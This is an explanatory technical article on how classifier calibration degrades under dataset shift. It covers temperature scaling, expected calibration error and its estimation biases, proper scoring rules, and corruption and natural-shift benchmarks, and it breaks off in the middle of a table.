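# How classifier calibration degrades under dataset shift

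## Confidence, calibration and dataset shift

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might label an X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers attach a probability to their answer, and calibration is the agreement between that probability and how often the answer is right. Developers usually check calibration on data much like the training data, but the data change when hospitals buy new scanners, diseases become more or less common, or camera lenses wear. Such changes are called dataset shift, and a classifier that was well calibrated before a shift can be badly calibrated after it. Research on calibration predates machine learning by decades, as Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classifier Calibration*, but research on how it behaves under shift is much newer.

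### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a neural network classifier with K classes produces K real numbers, one per class. These are the logits, and a larger logit means stronger support for its class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and the confidence is that probability, here 0.67.

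A softmax turns any three numbers into three that add up to one, so an output of 0.67 is not necessarily a real frequency. Checking whether answers with confidence 0.67 are right about two times in three requires labelled data.

### Calibration is not accuracy

A classifier has perfect top-label calibration if, for every value c between 0 and 1,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

If a classifier is top-label calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. The classifier is overconfident if fewer are right and underconfident if more are. Top-label calibration covers only the predicted class. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) also defines class-wise calibration, which applies the same requirement to each class separately. For example, among all patients to whom the classifier gives a 10% probability of pneumonia, 10% should have it, whether or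 not pneumonia was the predicted class.

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a city, and a forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days with that forecast, but the forecast does not distinguish one day from another. The equivalent classifier always predicts "dry" with confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use a predictor of this sort to show that calibration alone does not guarantee that a predictor is useful. A classifier can also be accurate but badly calibrated, for example if it is right on 95% of inputs with a confidence of 0.6 on each.

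If the forecaster moves to a city where it rains on 60% of days, the same forecast is off by 30 points. Calibration depends on both the classifier and the data distribution, which is why Gopalan and Hu's formal definition specifies the distribution. Calibration also holds only on average. In another of their examples, a disease predictor is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall figure. If those patients became common, the predictor's error on them would become its main source of miscalibration.

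### Temperature scaling and other calibrators

A calibrator is a function, fitted after training, that maps a model's outputs to better calibrated probabilities. The standard one is temperature scaling, which fits a single number T, the temperature:

1. Hold out some labelled examples that the network did not train on. This is the calibration set.
2. Run the network on them and store the logits zᵢ and the correct labels yᵢ.
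3. Find the T > 0 that minimises the average negative log-likelihood, −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that softmax(zᵢ/T) gives to the correct label yᵢ. Confident mistakes cost the most under this measure.
4. Keep T fixed. For every new input, divide all the logits by T before applying the softmax.

With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 from above become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.67 to 0.51. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, towards 1/K as T grows, and a temperature below 1 raises it. Dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

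Fitting the temperature T in step 3 is easy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the loss is convex in 1/T and has a single minimum as long as the calibration set contains at least one misclassified example. If it contains none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes every confidence towards 1. This can happen by chance with a small calibration set and makes the model overconfident, but requiring T to be at least 1 prevents it. Their analysis also shows that at the fitted temperature, the loss observed on the calibration set equals the loss expected if the adjusted probabilities were true, though this match is only an average over one particular dataset.

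Several other calibrators appear throughout the literature on shift.

| Calibrator | What it does | Can the predicted class change? |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | For two classes: multiplies the logit by a number a, adds a number b, and converts the result to a probability with the sigmoid, the two-class form of the softmax | Yes, if b moves an input across 0.5 |
| Vector scaling | Multiplies each class's logit by its own number and adds an offset for that class | Yes |
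| Isotonic regression | Replaces each probability using a step function that never decreases | Yes, when fitted class by class; a variant avoids this |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | Takes a weighted average of the temperature-scaled prediction, the original prediction and the uniform prediction 1/K | No |

Choosing a calibrator means trading flexibility against the amount of labelled data needed. *Mix-n-Match* (2020), which introduced ensemble temperature scaling, argues that a calibrator should preserve accuracy, need little data and be able to express complicated corrections, and that no earlier method met all three requirements. Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Mattei and Loureiro prove that among calibrators linear in the logits (or in the log-probabilities), temperature scaling is the only one that always keeps the predicted class. A more flexible calibrator must therefore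 be nonlinear or change some predictions.

### The 2017 result

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularized temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They knew of no earlier use of it for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same parameter to test two-class forecasts.

Research from 2005 found neural networks well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues compared the 5-layer LeNet, an old design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. They then tested networks on six image datasets and four text datasets, and typically found an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10%. ECE is the average absolute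 difference between confidence and accuracy over bins of predictions.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" found that miscalibration grew with network depth and width, and with weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but did not claim that these caused it. Its explanation is plausible. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence in them. In one CIFAR-100 run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test log-likelihood got worse, so the network's classifications improved at the expense of its probabilities.

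A single temperature removed most of the miscalibration. On CIFAR-100 it cut the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. For a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, ECE fell from 5.48% to 1.86%. More flexible methods mostly did no better on images. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, making it almost equivalent to temperature scaling. Matrix scaling, which also mixes the logits of different classes, overfitted the calibration set so badly that it raised the CIFAR-100 ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 25.49%.

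These figures describe networks from 2017. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that some newer image models are underconfident on in-distribution data, though a single temperature still improves their calibration there. The more lasting limitation is Guo and colleagues' stated assumption that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution.

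### Kinds of dataset shift

The training and validation data come from the source distribution p(x, y), where x is the input and y is its correct label. The data the classifier receives later come from the target distribution q(x, y). Data drawn from p are in-distribution. Dataset shift is any difference between the two distributions, q(x, y) ≠ p(x, y), as *Shift Happens* (2021) also defines it.

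That definition is too broad to work with. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme case in which the images stay the same, but every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. Nobody could detect this change from the images alone. A workable definition therefore has to assume that some part of the distribution stays fixed. A joint distribution can be factored as p(x)p(y|x) or p(y)p(x|y), and the usual kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

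Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency while the probability of each label given the input stays the same, so q(x, y) = q(x)p(y|x). The textbook's example is a cat-and-dog classifier that was trained on photographs and then receives cartoons. Calibration can still degrade, because accuracy at a given confidence is an average over all the inputs that receive that confidence, and covariate shift can change the proportions of those inputs. Suppose a classifier gives confidence 0.8 to some easy images and some hard ones, and is right on 90% of the easy images and 70% of the hard ones. If the two kinds are equally common, its accuracy at that confidence is 80%, which matches the confidence. If hard images come to make up 90% of these images, accuracy at the same confidence falls to 72%.

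Under label shift, the class frequencies change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so q(x, y) = q(y)p(x|y). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia classifier whose training data contain 0.1% pneumonia patients. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, but more patients have it, and the classifier's probabilities still reflect the old rate. By Bayes' rule, an X-ray pattern 100 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it implies a probability of about 9% when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and 84% when 5% have it.

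Finally, p(y|x) itself can change, so that the same input calls for a different label. This is often called concept shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* describes hospitals that use slightly different grading scales or different annotators, such as trainees at one and senior radiologists at another. An identical scan then gets a different label depending on where it is read. Without explicit assumptions about how the labels changed, there is no clear fix, and someone may have to relabel part of the data.

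Real shifts are rarely pure covariate shift or pure label shift. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses chest X-ray data in which the scanner, the patient population and the share of diseased patients all differ between source and target. A method that assumes one type of shift relies on that type being the dominant change.

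Some shifted inputs still belong to one of the classifier's classes, while others belong to none. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested digit classifiers on both kinds. A rotated 7 is still a 7, but an image from Not-MNIST, a collection of letters, is not a digit, so every answer is wrong and the best possible result is low confidence. Detecting such inputs is the task of a neighbouring field, out-of-distribution detection. Calibration under shift mainly concerns inputs like the rotated 7, which have a correct class, so that confidence can be meaningfully compared with accuracy.

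### Acting on a confidence

Many systems use confidence to decide whether to answer. Guo and colleagues mention a diagnostic network that passes the case to a doctor when its confidence is low, and a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when the camera network has low confidence. Suppose a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 10, a correct one has a loss of 0, and referring the patient to a doctor has a loss of 1. If the classifier is calibrated, answering at confidence c has an expected loss of 10(1 − c), so it should answer when c is above 0.9 and refer the patient otherwise. Gopalan and Hu make the same point using the decision to carry an umbrella. If the forecasts are calibrated, a person can use the threshold that would be best with the true probabilities, and their expected loss is exactly the one calculated from the forecasts.

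Dataset shift breaks this rule without any visible sign. If answers with a confidence of 0.95 are now right only 70% of the time, the average loss is 3 units per answer, but the system keeps giving them because 0.95 is still above the 0.9 threshold. The harm comes from confidence staying high while accuracy falls. If confidence fell too, the system would refer more patients, and the lower accuracy would be tolerable.

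Ovadia and colleagues found that fitting a temperature before a dataset shift does not guarantee good calibration after it, and the problem persists in newer models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models pretrained on satellite imagery, with temperatures fitted on clear images. Under moderately heavy artificial cloud, one model had an ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it, so its confidence and accuracy differed by about 40 percentage points on average in both cases.

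## Measuring calibration error on shifted data

Developers need labelled examples from both the source and the target distribution to measure how a shift affects calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure, but it does not show whether confidences are too high or too low, and it depends partly on the number of examples and how developers group them. It is best read alongside the signed gap between average confidence and accuracy, and a score that also reflects accuracy.

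### ECE and the signed gap

To compute ECE, sort the n predictions by confidence into bins, usually 15 bins of equal width. If bin m contains nₘ predictions with mean confidence confₘ, and a share accₘ of them are right, then

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) |accₘ − confₘ|

The signed gap is the mean confidence of all the predictions minus their accuracy, which is the same sum without the absolute values:

signed gap = Σₘ (nₘ/n) (confₘ − accₘ)

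The signed calibration error is positive for an overconfident classifier and negative for an underconfident one. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions on source data and 1,000 on target data, and uses only two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right on source data | Right on target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 588 (98%) | 480 (80%) |
| 0.60 | 400 | 220 (55%) | 220 (55%) |

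On the source data, mean confidence is 0.810 and accuracy is 0.808, so the signed gap is 0.002. ECE is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.038. The signed gap is close to zero because the classifier is underconfident at 0.95 and overconfident at 0.60, and the two errors almost cancel. The absolute values in ECE prevent this cancellation, but they also remove the direction of the errors.

On the target data, mean confidence is still 0.810 but accuracy is 0.700. ECE and the signed gap are now both 0.11, because the classifier is overconfident at both confidence levels. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that calibration error is never smaller than the absolute value of the signed gap. When the two are equal, all the errors have the same sign.

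Neither number shows the confidence levels at which accuracy fell. Accuracy did not change at confidence 0.60 but fell by 18 points at 0.95, where a system that answers only when its confidence is at least 0.9 would still give its answers.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits calibration error into overconfident and underconfident parts. In this example, the parts are 0.020 and 0.018 on the source data, and 0.110 and 0 on the target data. Their sum is the ECE and their difference is the signed gap, so reporting both parts gives the error's size and direction.

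Accuracy and mean confidence cannot replace ECE. Suppose a language model grades answers, giving half of them a 25% probability of being correct and the other half 75%. If 25% of the first half and 75% of the second are correct, the grader is perfectly calibrated. If those shares are swapped, the answers' overall accuracy and the grader's mean confidence stay the same, but every probability is off by 50 points. Afrin and Shihab tested such graders on eight kinds of task, from mathematics to summarization, and found that the change in accuracy between tasks only weakly predicted whether a calibrator would transfer (correlation 0.25, 95% interval −0.09 to 0.55).

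### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. A perfectly calibrated classifier follows the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. In the example, the source diagram has one point slightly above the diagonal and one slightly below it. On the target data, the point at 0.95 drops well below the diagonal while the point at 0.60 stays where it was, a difference between bins that the two summary numbers don't show.

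Guo and colleagues point out that a reliability diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin, and they print a histogram of the confidences above it. The histogram is especially useful under shift because the distribution of confidences can change. A bin with a large gap between confidence and accuracy may contain ten predictions on the source data and a thousand on the target data.

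### The Brier score and log-likelihood

The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood are proper scoring rules: a classifier gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. If pᵢₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to class k for example i, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, then

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

The negative log-likelihood, which temperature scaling minimises, is the average of −log p over the examples, where p is the probability of the correct class. Lower is better for both. Some papers, including that of Ovadia and colleagues, also divide the Brier score by the number of classes. With two classes, this makes it the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. That version splits into three parts:

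Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is Σₘ (nₘ/n)(confₘ − accₘ)². It measures miscalibration, like ECE, but with squared gaps.
- Resolution is Σₘ (nₘ/n)(accₘ − acc)², where acc is the overall accuracy. It is high when confidence separates the answers that are likely to be right from those that are not.
- Uncertainty is acc(1 − acc), which is largest when half the answers are right.

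The split is exact when all predictions in a bin have the same confidence, as in the example. The last column below shows the target data again with the confidences corrected to 0.80 and 0.55, which makes the classifier perfectly calibrated on that data.

| | Source | Target | Target, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.808 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| ECE | 0.038 | 0.110 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0 |
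| Resolution | 0.044 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty | 0.155 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Brier score | 0.112 | 0.210 | 0.195 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.343 | 0.661 | 0.575 |

The Brier score rises from 0.112 on the source data to 0.210 on the target data, but only about 13% of that increase comes from reliability. The rest comes from lower accuracy and from confidence separating right and wrong answers less well. Even with perfect calibration, the Brier score on the target data would be 0.195. A rising Brier score under shift is therefore not by itself evidence of worse calibration.

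The same is true of negative log-likelihood, although miscalibration accounts for more of its increase, about 24%. A single wrong answer at confidence 0.95 adds 3.0 to the sum, compared with 0.51 for a right answer at 0.60. Ovadia and colleagues warn that negative log-likelihood can put too much weight on very small probabilities, and that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events.

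In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) partly remove the effect of accuracy when they compare models. They fit a straight line that predicts Brier score from classification error, then measure how far each model lies above or below it. A model below the line has a better Brier score than its accuracy alone would suggest.

ECE has the opposite weakness. It can be perfect for predictions as useless as the constant rain forecast. Suppose noise makes images from ten equally common classes unrecognizable, and the classifier gives every class a probability of 10%. It is right 10% of the time, so its ECE and signed gap are both zero. ECE could improve as the noise gets stronger. The full Brier score, summed over all ten classes, is a poor 0.90. Scoring only the confidence in the predicted class would give 0.09, which looks better than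 the source score in the table. The full version is therefore the safer choice with more than two classes.

### Why binned ECE is biased

The example had hundreds of predictions in each bin, all with the same confidence. Real bins mix different confidences, which lowers ECE, and often contain few predictions, which raises it.

Mixing lowers ECE because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel. With a single bin, ECE is the absolute signed gap, so the source data in the example would have an ECE of 0.002 instead of 0.038. Kumar, Liang and Ma prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) that binning never overstates calibration error when data is unlimited. They also show that for any choice of bins there is a case where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. For an ImageNet classifier they had recalibrated, 15 bins gave an error of about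 0.02, and finer bins suggested that the true error was at least twice as high.

Small bins raise ECE because chance moves the observed accuracy away from the true accuracy, and the absolute value counts every such difference as an error. A perfectly calibrated classifier therefore has a positive ECE on any realistic test set. Minderer and colleagues give the bias for the squared gap in a bin of nₘ predictions:

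bias = (1/nₘ) (Var[A] + Var[C] − 2 Cov[A, C])

Here A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the confidence. If the confidences in a bin are almost equal, the bias is close to accₘ(1 − accₘ)/nₘ. It is small when accuracy is near 100% and largest at 50%.

Dataset shift usually lowers accuracy, which can raise measured ECE even if calibration does not change. For example, if a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions in a bin, all with confidence 0.95, sampling noise produces an average gap of about 0.017 between confidence and observed accuracy. If the target images are blurry and the classifier correctly lowers its confidence to 0.60, the average gap rises to about 0.039, so measured ECE more than doubles even though the classifier is still perfectly calibrated.

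The number of bins can reverse a conclusion. Minderer and colleagues measured a family of image classifiers on 40,000 ImageNet images after temperature scaling. The more accurate models had higher ECE with 15 bins of about 2,667 images each, but lower ECE with 5,000 bins of eight images each. In a bin of eight predictions with a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.12 between observed and true accuracy. The 5,000-bin comparison therefore mostly measured noise, which is greater for less accurate models. The same effect could make calibration appear to worsen with severity in a corruption benchmark.

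### Better estimators

The simplest improvement is to use equal-mass bins, which each contain the same number of predictions. Neural networks often give most of their predictions a confidence near 1, so equal-width bins put most of the data in the top bin and leave the others nearly empty. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated data that resembled the outputs of ten real image classifiers, so that they knew the true calibration error. They found that equal-mass bins consistently gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins.

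The number of bins still matters. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) finds that the best number of bins, which balances the two biases, grows with the cube root of the number of test examples. Halving the upper bound on the remaining bias then takes eight times as much data.

Roelofs and colleagues propose a "sweep" estimator that chooses the number of bins automatically, adding equal-mass bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. When they used it to choose the best of three calibrators for each of the ten classifiers, its choice matched the one given by their best estimate of the true error seven times, compared with three for standard ECE. However, the estimator assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, and they explicitly set aside differences between datasets that could break this pattern. The assumption is less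 safe on shifted data, because a corruption could produce a group of inputs on which the classifier is very confident and usually wrong.

A debiased estimator instead subtracts the expected effect of chance. For the squared error, Kumar and colleagues use

Σₘ (nₘ/n) [(confₘ − accₘ)² − accₘ(1 − accₘ)/(nₘ − 1)]

The subtracted term estimates the bias described above. With this correction, the number of examples needed provably grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of in proportion to it. Ordinary ECE has no equally simple correction, but *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes an approximate one. It treats each bin's accuracy as a random draw around the observed value, calculates how much this randomness inflates ECE, and subtracts that amount.

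Berta and colleagues avoid bins altogether. For two-class problems, or for the confidence in the predicted class, their method works as follows:

1. Split the labelled data into five parts.
2. Fit a calibrator on four of them. Theirs starts with temperature scaling and adds a correction learned by decision trees.
3. For each prediction in the fifth part, take the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the confidence. Reverse the sign if the calibrator lowered that confidence.
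4. Repeat until each part has been left out once, and average the results.

The calibrator only has to find whether each confidence should be raised or lowered, not by how much. A wrong direction can only lower the expected result, so the estimate is on average no higher than the true calibration error. Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators on data built from 176 two-class classifiers, with known calibration errors. Most methods that used the same examples for fitting and evaluation overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the new method. However, ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied in accuracy with the new method's default version. The benchmark used tabular data without a deliberate shift, but its results suggest that equal-mass ECE is still a reasonable default for two-class problems.

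### Confidence intervals and sample size

Small target datasets limit all of these methods. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. They measured the root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so these figures are only a rough guide for ordinary ECE.

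Developers often estimate the uncertainty in a calibration error with the bootstrap, which recalculates the error on many random resamples of the test data. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, found that bootstrap intervals contain the true error too rarely, especially when that error is small. They derive an interval for the squared error that accounts for the estimate behaving differently near zero. If the interval includes zero, the test data don't show that the classifier is miscalibrated. For such tests, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends a debiased estimator, because tests that use the standard one reject well-calibrated models too often.

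Someone approving a classifier for use may instead want an upper limit on its calibration error. In *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) explain that no finite dataset can provide one without some assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence. For two-class problems, they add a little random noise to the classifier's output probabilities, which guarantees that accuracy varies smoothly with the new probabilities, whatever the data. The noise had almost no effect on classification performance in their experiments. Because the guarantee comes from the noise rather than the source distribution, it also holds on shifted data, provided the labelled examples come from the target distribution.

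The signed gap is much easier to estimate. It is a plain average, so it has neither of the biases of binned ECE, and the usual standard error formula applies. In the worked example, the target gap is 0.11 ± 0.03 with 1,000 labels, and would be about 0.11 ± 0.06 with 200. Even 200 labels would be enough to show that the classifier had become overconfident.

### What to report

For each level of shift, including no shift, a report should give accuracy, the signed gap, ECE and at least one proper score. Averages over several levels can mislead. For example, a classifier with a signed gap of −0.05 at severity 1 and +0.05 at severity 5 has an average gap of zero. The report should also state the number of bins used for ECE, whether they have equal width or equal mass, and the number of examples. The numbers of bins and examples should be the same at every level, so that a smaller target dataset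 doesn't make calibration look worse.

Lower accuracy can inflate ECE, and a simulation can estimate by how much. The simulation takes the classifier's confidences on the target data, randomly marks each prediction correct with a probability equal to its confidence, and computes ECE. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier would have with those confidences. Only an observed ECE above that range is evidence of miscalibration.

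With few labels, ECE should be a secondary result. Afrin and Shihab had only 24 test examples per task, so they used the Brier score and log-likelihood as their main measures, computed ECE with four equal-mass bins, and interpreted it only in aggregate.

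## Choosing test data: synthetic corruptions and natural shifts

The best data for measuring calibration under shift are labelled examples from the actual target distribution. Developers often have none before deployment, so they rely on public test sets. Some of these contain synthetic corruptions, which are images that researchers have blurred, darkened or otherwise altered. Others contain natural shifts, which are unaltered images that differ from the training data, for example because they come from another hospital. Corruptions allow more controlled measurements, but good results on them do not guarantee good results on natural shifts.

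### Synthetic corruptions

The standard corruption benchmarks are ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images.

| Category | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
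| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type of corruption has five severities, from barely noticeable to destructive, so each image appears in 75 corrupted versions, all with the original label. Some corruptions also vary at random, such as fog, whose pattern differs from image to image. CIFAR-10-C applies the same method to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

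A developer can plot accuracy, the signed gap and ECE at each of a corruption's five severities to see where calibration starts to fail. Nobody has to label new images. Class frequencies and the number of examples are the same at every severity, so neither can explain a difference between two levels.

Testing on clean and corrupted versions of the same images makes comparisons more precise. Suppose a classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 clean images and on 700 of them after blurring, because 120 answers changed from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. The drop in accuracy is 10 ± 2.2 points. If the blurred images were a separate sample, the uncertainty would be ± 3.8 points, and matching the paired test's precision would take almost three times as many images. Pairing also makes the signed gap's change more precise if the classifier's errors on the clean and corrupted versions are correlated.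 However, the 75 versions of an image are not independent examples, so a bootstrap interval for an average over corruptions should resample the original images and keep all versions of each one together.

Researchers usually treat corruptions as covariate shift, which assumes that p(y|x) stays the same. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun et al., 2026) uses the term this way for CIFAR-10-C but does not test that assumption. A heavily blurred cat may look like a dog even to a person. Its label still records what the original photograph showed, so a developer can still measure calibration, but a well-calibrated classifier should be less confident on the blurred image.

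The same severity level can be harder for one type of corruption than for another. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often hides an object's class more than a change in brightness does. To make corruption types comparable, they divide a classifier's errors on each type by those of AlexNet, an early deep neural network. There is no obvious way to do the same for calibration error, because the baseline's ECE could be close to zero, which would make the ratio very large. A curve of ECE against severity is therefore meaningful for one type of corruption, but an average over several types depends on how strong the benchmark's designers made each one.

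Many developers randomly distort training images, a technique called data augmentation, which can also weaken the test. If the distortions include blur, blurred test images are no longer much of a shift. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained on particular corruptions mostly became robust only to those corruptions. To avoid weakening the test, Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test types and provide four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation.

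Each corruption in ImageNet-C imitates a real effect, such as sensor noise in low light or ice on a lens, but the benchmark omits many other real changes. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C includes no occlusion, translation or rotation. The benchmark also has no unfamiliar dog breeds, new hospitals or foreign streets.

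### Natural shifts

Natural shifts cover such changes, but with less control. The target images have no clean counterparts, and several properties usually change together.

| Dataset | Main difference from the source data | What else to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure | Images are harder for people to recognize |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | Only 200 of the 1,000 classes |
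| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches instead of photographs | Shares images with ImageNet-R |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that ResNet-50 networks misclassified | Only 200 classes; selection by model error |
| ObjectNet | Unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | Only 113 classes shared with ImageNet; some doubtful labels |
| Living17 and Entity30 | Unseen subtypes of known classes | Only 17 and 30 broad classes |
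| iWildCam (from WILDS) | Wildlife cameras in new places | Different class frequencies |
| Camelyon (from WILDS) | Tissue slides with different staining | Several laboratory practices may change together |
| EMBED | Mammograms from a different scanner | Unequal class sizes |
| Chest X-rays | Different scanners and patients | Different share of diseased patients |

WILDS collects datasets with real shifts. Living17 and Entity30 group ImageNet's classes into broader ones, then use different subtypes for training and testing. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from some breeds and be tested on others. The broad classes stay balanced, so changed class frequencies cannot explain a loss of calibration.

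**ImageNetV2.** Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs from the image-hosting site Flickr and paid online workers to select those that showed a given class. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency. From one pool of candidates, they built three test sets of 10,000 correctly labelled images each, which differed only in how they used this number:

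| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to ImageNet | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of version changes accuracy by about 14 points. "ImageNetV2" without further detail usually means the first version, whose images were meant to be as easy to recognize as ImageNet's (0.71).

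Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that ImageNetV2's selection frequencies did not match ImageNet's. Recht and colleagues had estimated each frequency from only about ten workers, which made the estimates noisy. The Flickr candidates were probably harder to recognize on average than ImageNet's images, so a candidate's high score was more likely to be due to luck. When Engstrom and colleagues measured again with 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained. Poor calibration on ImageNetV2 may therefore mostly reflect harder images of the same kind as ImageNet's.

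**ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.** ImageNet's annotators had instructions to exclude drawings and paintings. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which consists of 30,000 renditions of ImageNet objects, including paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures and tattoos. Some are line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so the two datasets do not provide independent evidence.

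Whether ImageNet-R is a shift depends on the training data. Pretraining on about a billion Instagram images cut one network's ImageNet-R error from 57.5% to 24.2%. Instagram contains many artistic renditions, so the pretraining data may have included similar images. The same problem affects any model trained on large collections of web images.

**Reduced class lists.** ImageNet-R's 200 classes are easier to tell apart than the full 1,000 in ImageNet, because its designers avoided near-identical pairs such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. A standard ResNet-50 has an error of about 24% on all of ImageNet but 7.9% on those 200 classes. Its error on ImageNet-R is 63.9%, so the shift raises error by 56 percentage points. Comparing with the full ImageNet error would understate the increase as about 40 points.

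The class list also affects confidence directly. Suppose a classifier gives 0.45 to "goldfish", 0.40 to a class that is missing from the test set, and a total of 0.15 to the other test classes. If the developer removes the missing class before the softmax, the confidence in "goldfish" rises to 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. The source, target and calibration sets should therefore all use the same class list.

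**Label noise.** Label errors in test data can make a classifier look overconfident. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that correctly identifies every object with confidence 1 will have a signed gap of 0.05. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how ObjectNet's creators asked crowd workers for photographs with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Taori and colleagues note that a later study found possible label errors in ObjectNet, though a large accuracy drop remained after accounting for them.

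Four of the eight natural shifts that Roschewitz and colleagues studied also change the class frequencies, including those in their chest X-ray and eye-scan data. Poor calibration on this medical data could come from the new scanner, the new patients or the change in how common the disease is. One check is to reweight the labelled target examples so that each class has the same frequency as in the source data. If the signed gap then shrinks, the class frequencies probably caused part of it. Reweighting cannot correct for hospitals that grade the same scan differently.

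Some natural datasets separate such changes from the start. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize types of business from Google StreetView photographs, using North American images taken in 2019 with a new camera. Each test set then changed one property:

| Test set | ResNet-50 error |
|---|---|
| Same conditions as training | 27.2% |
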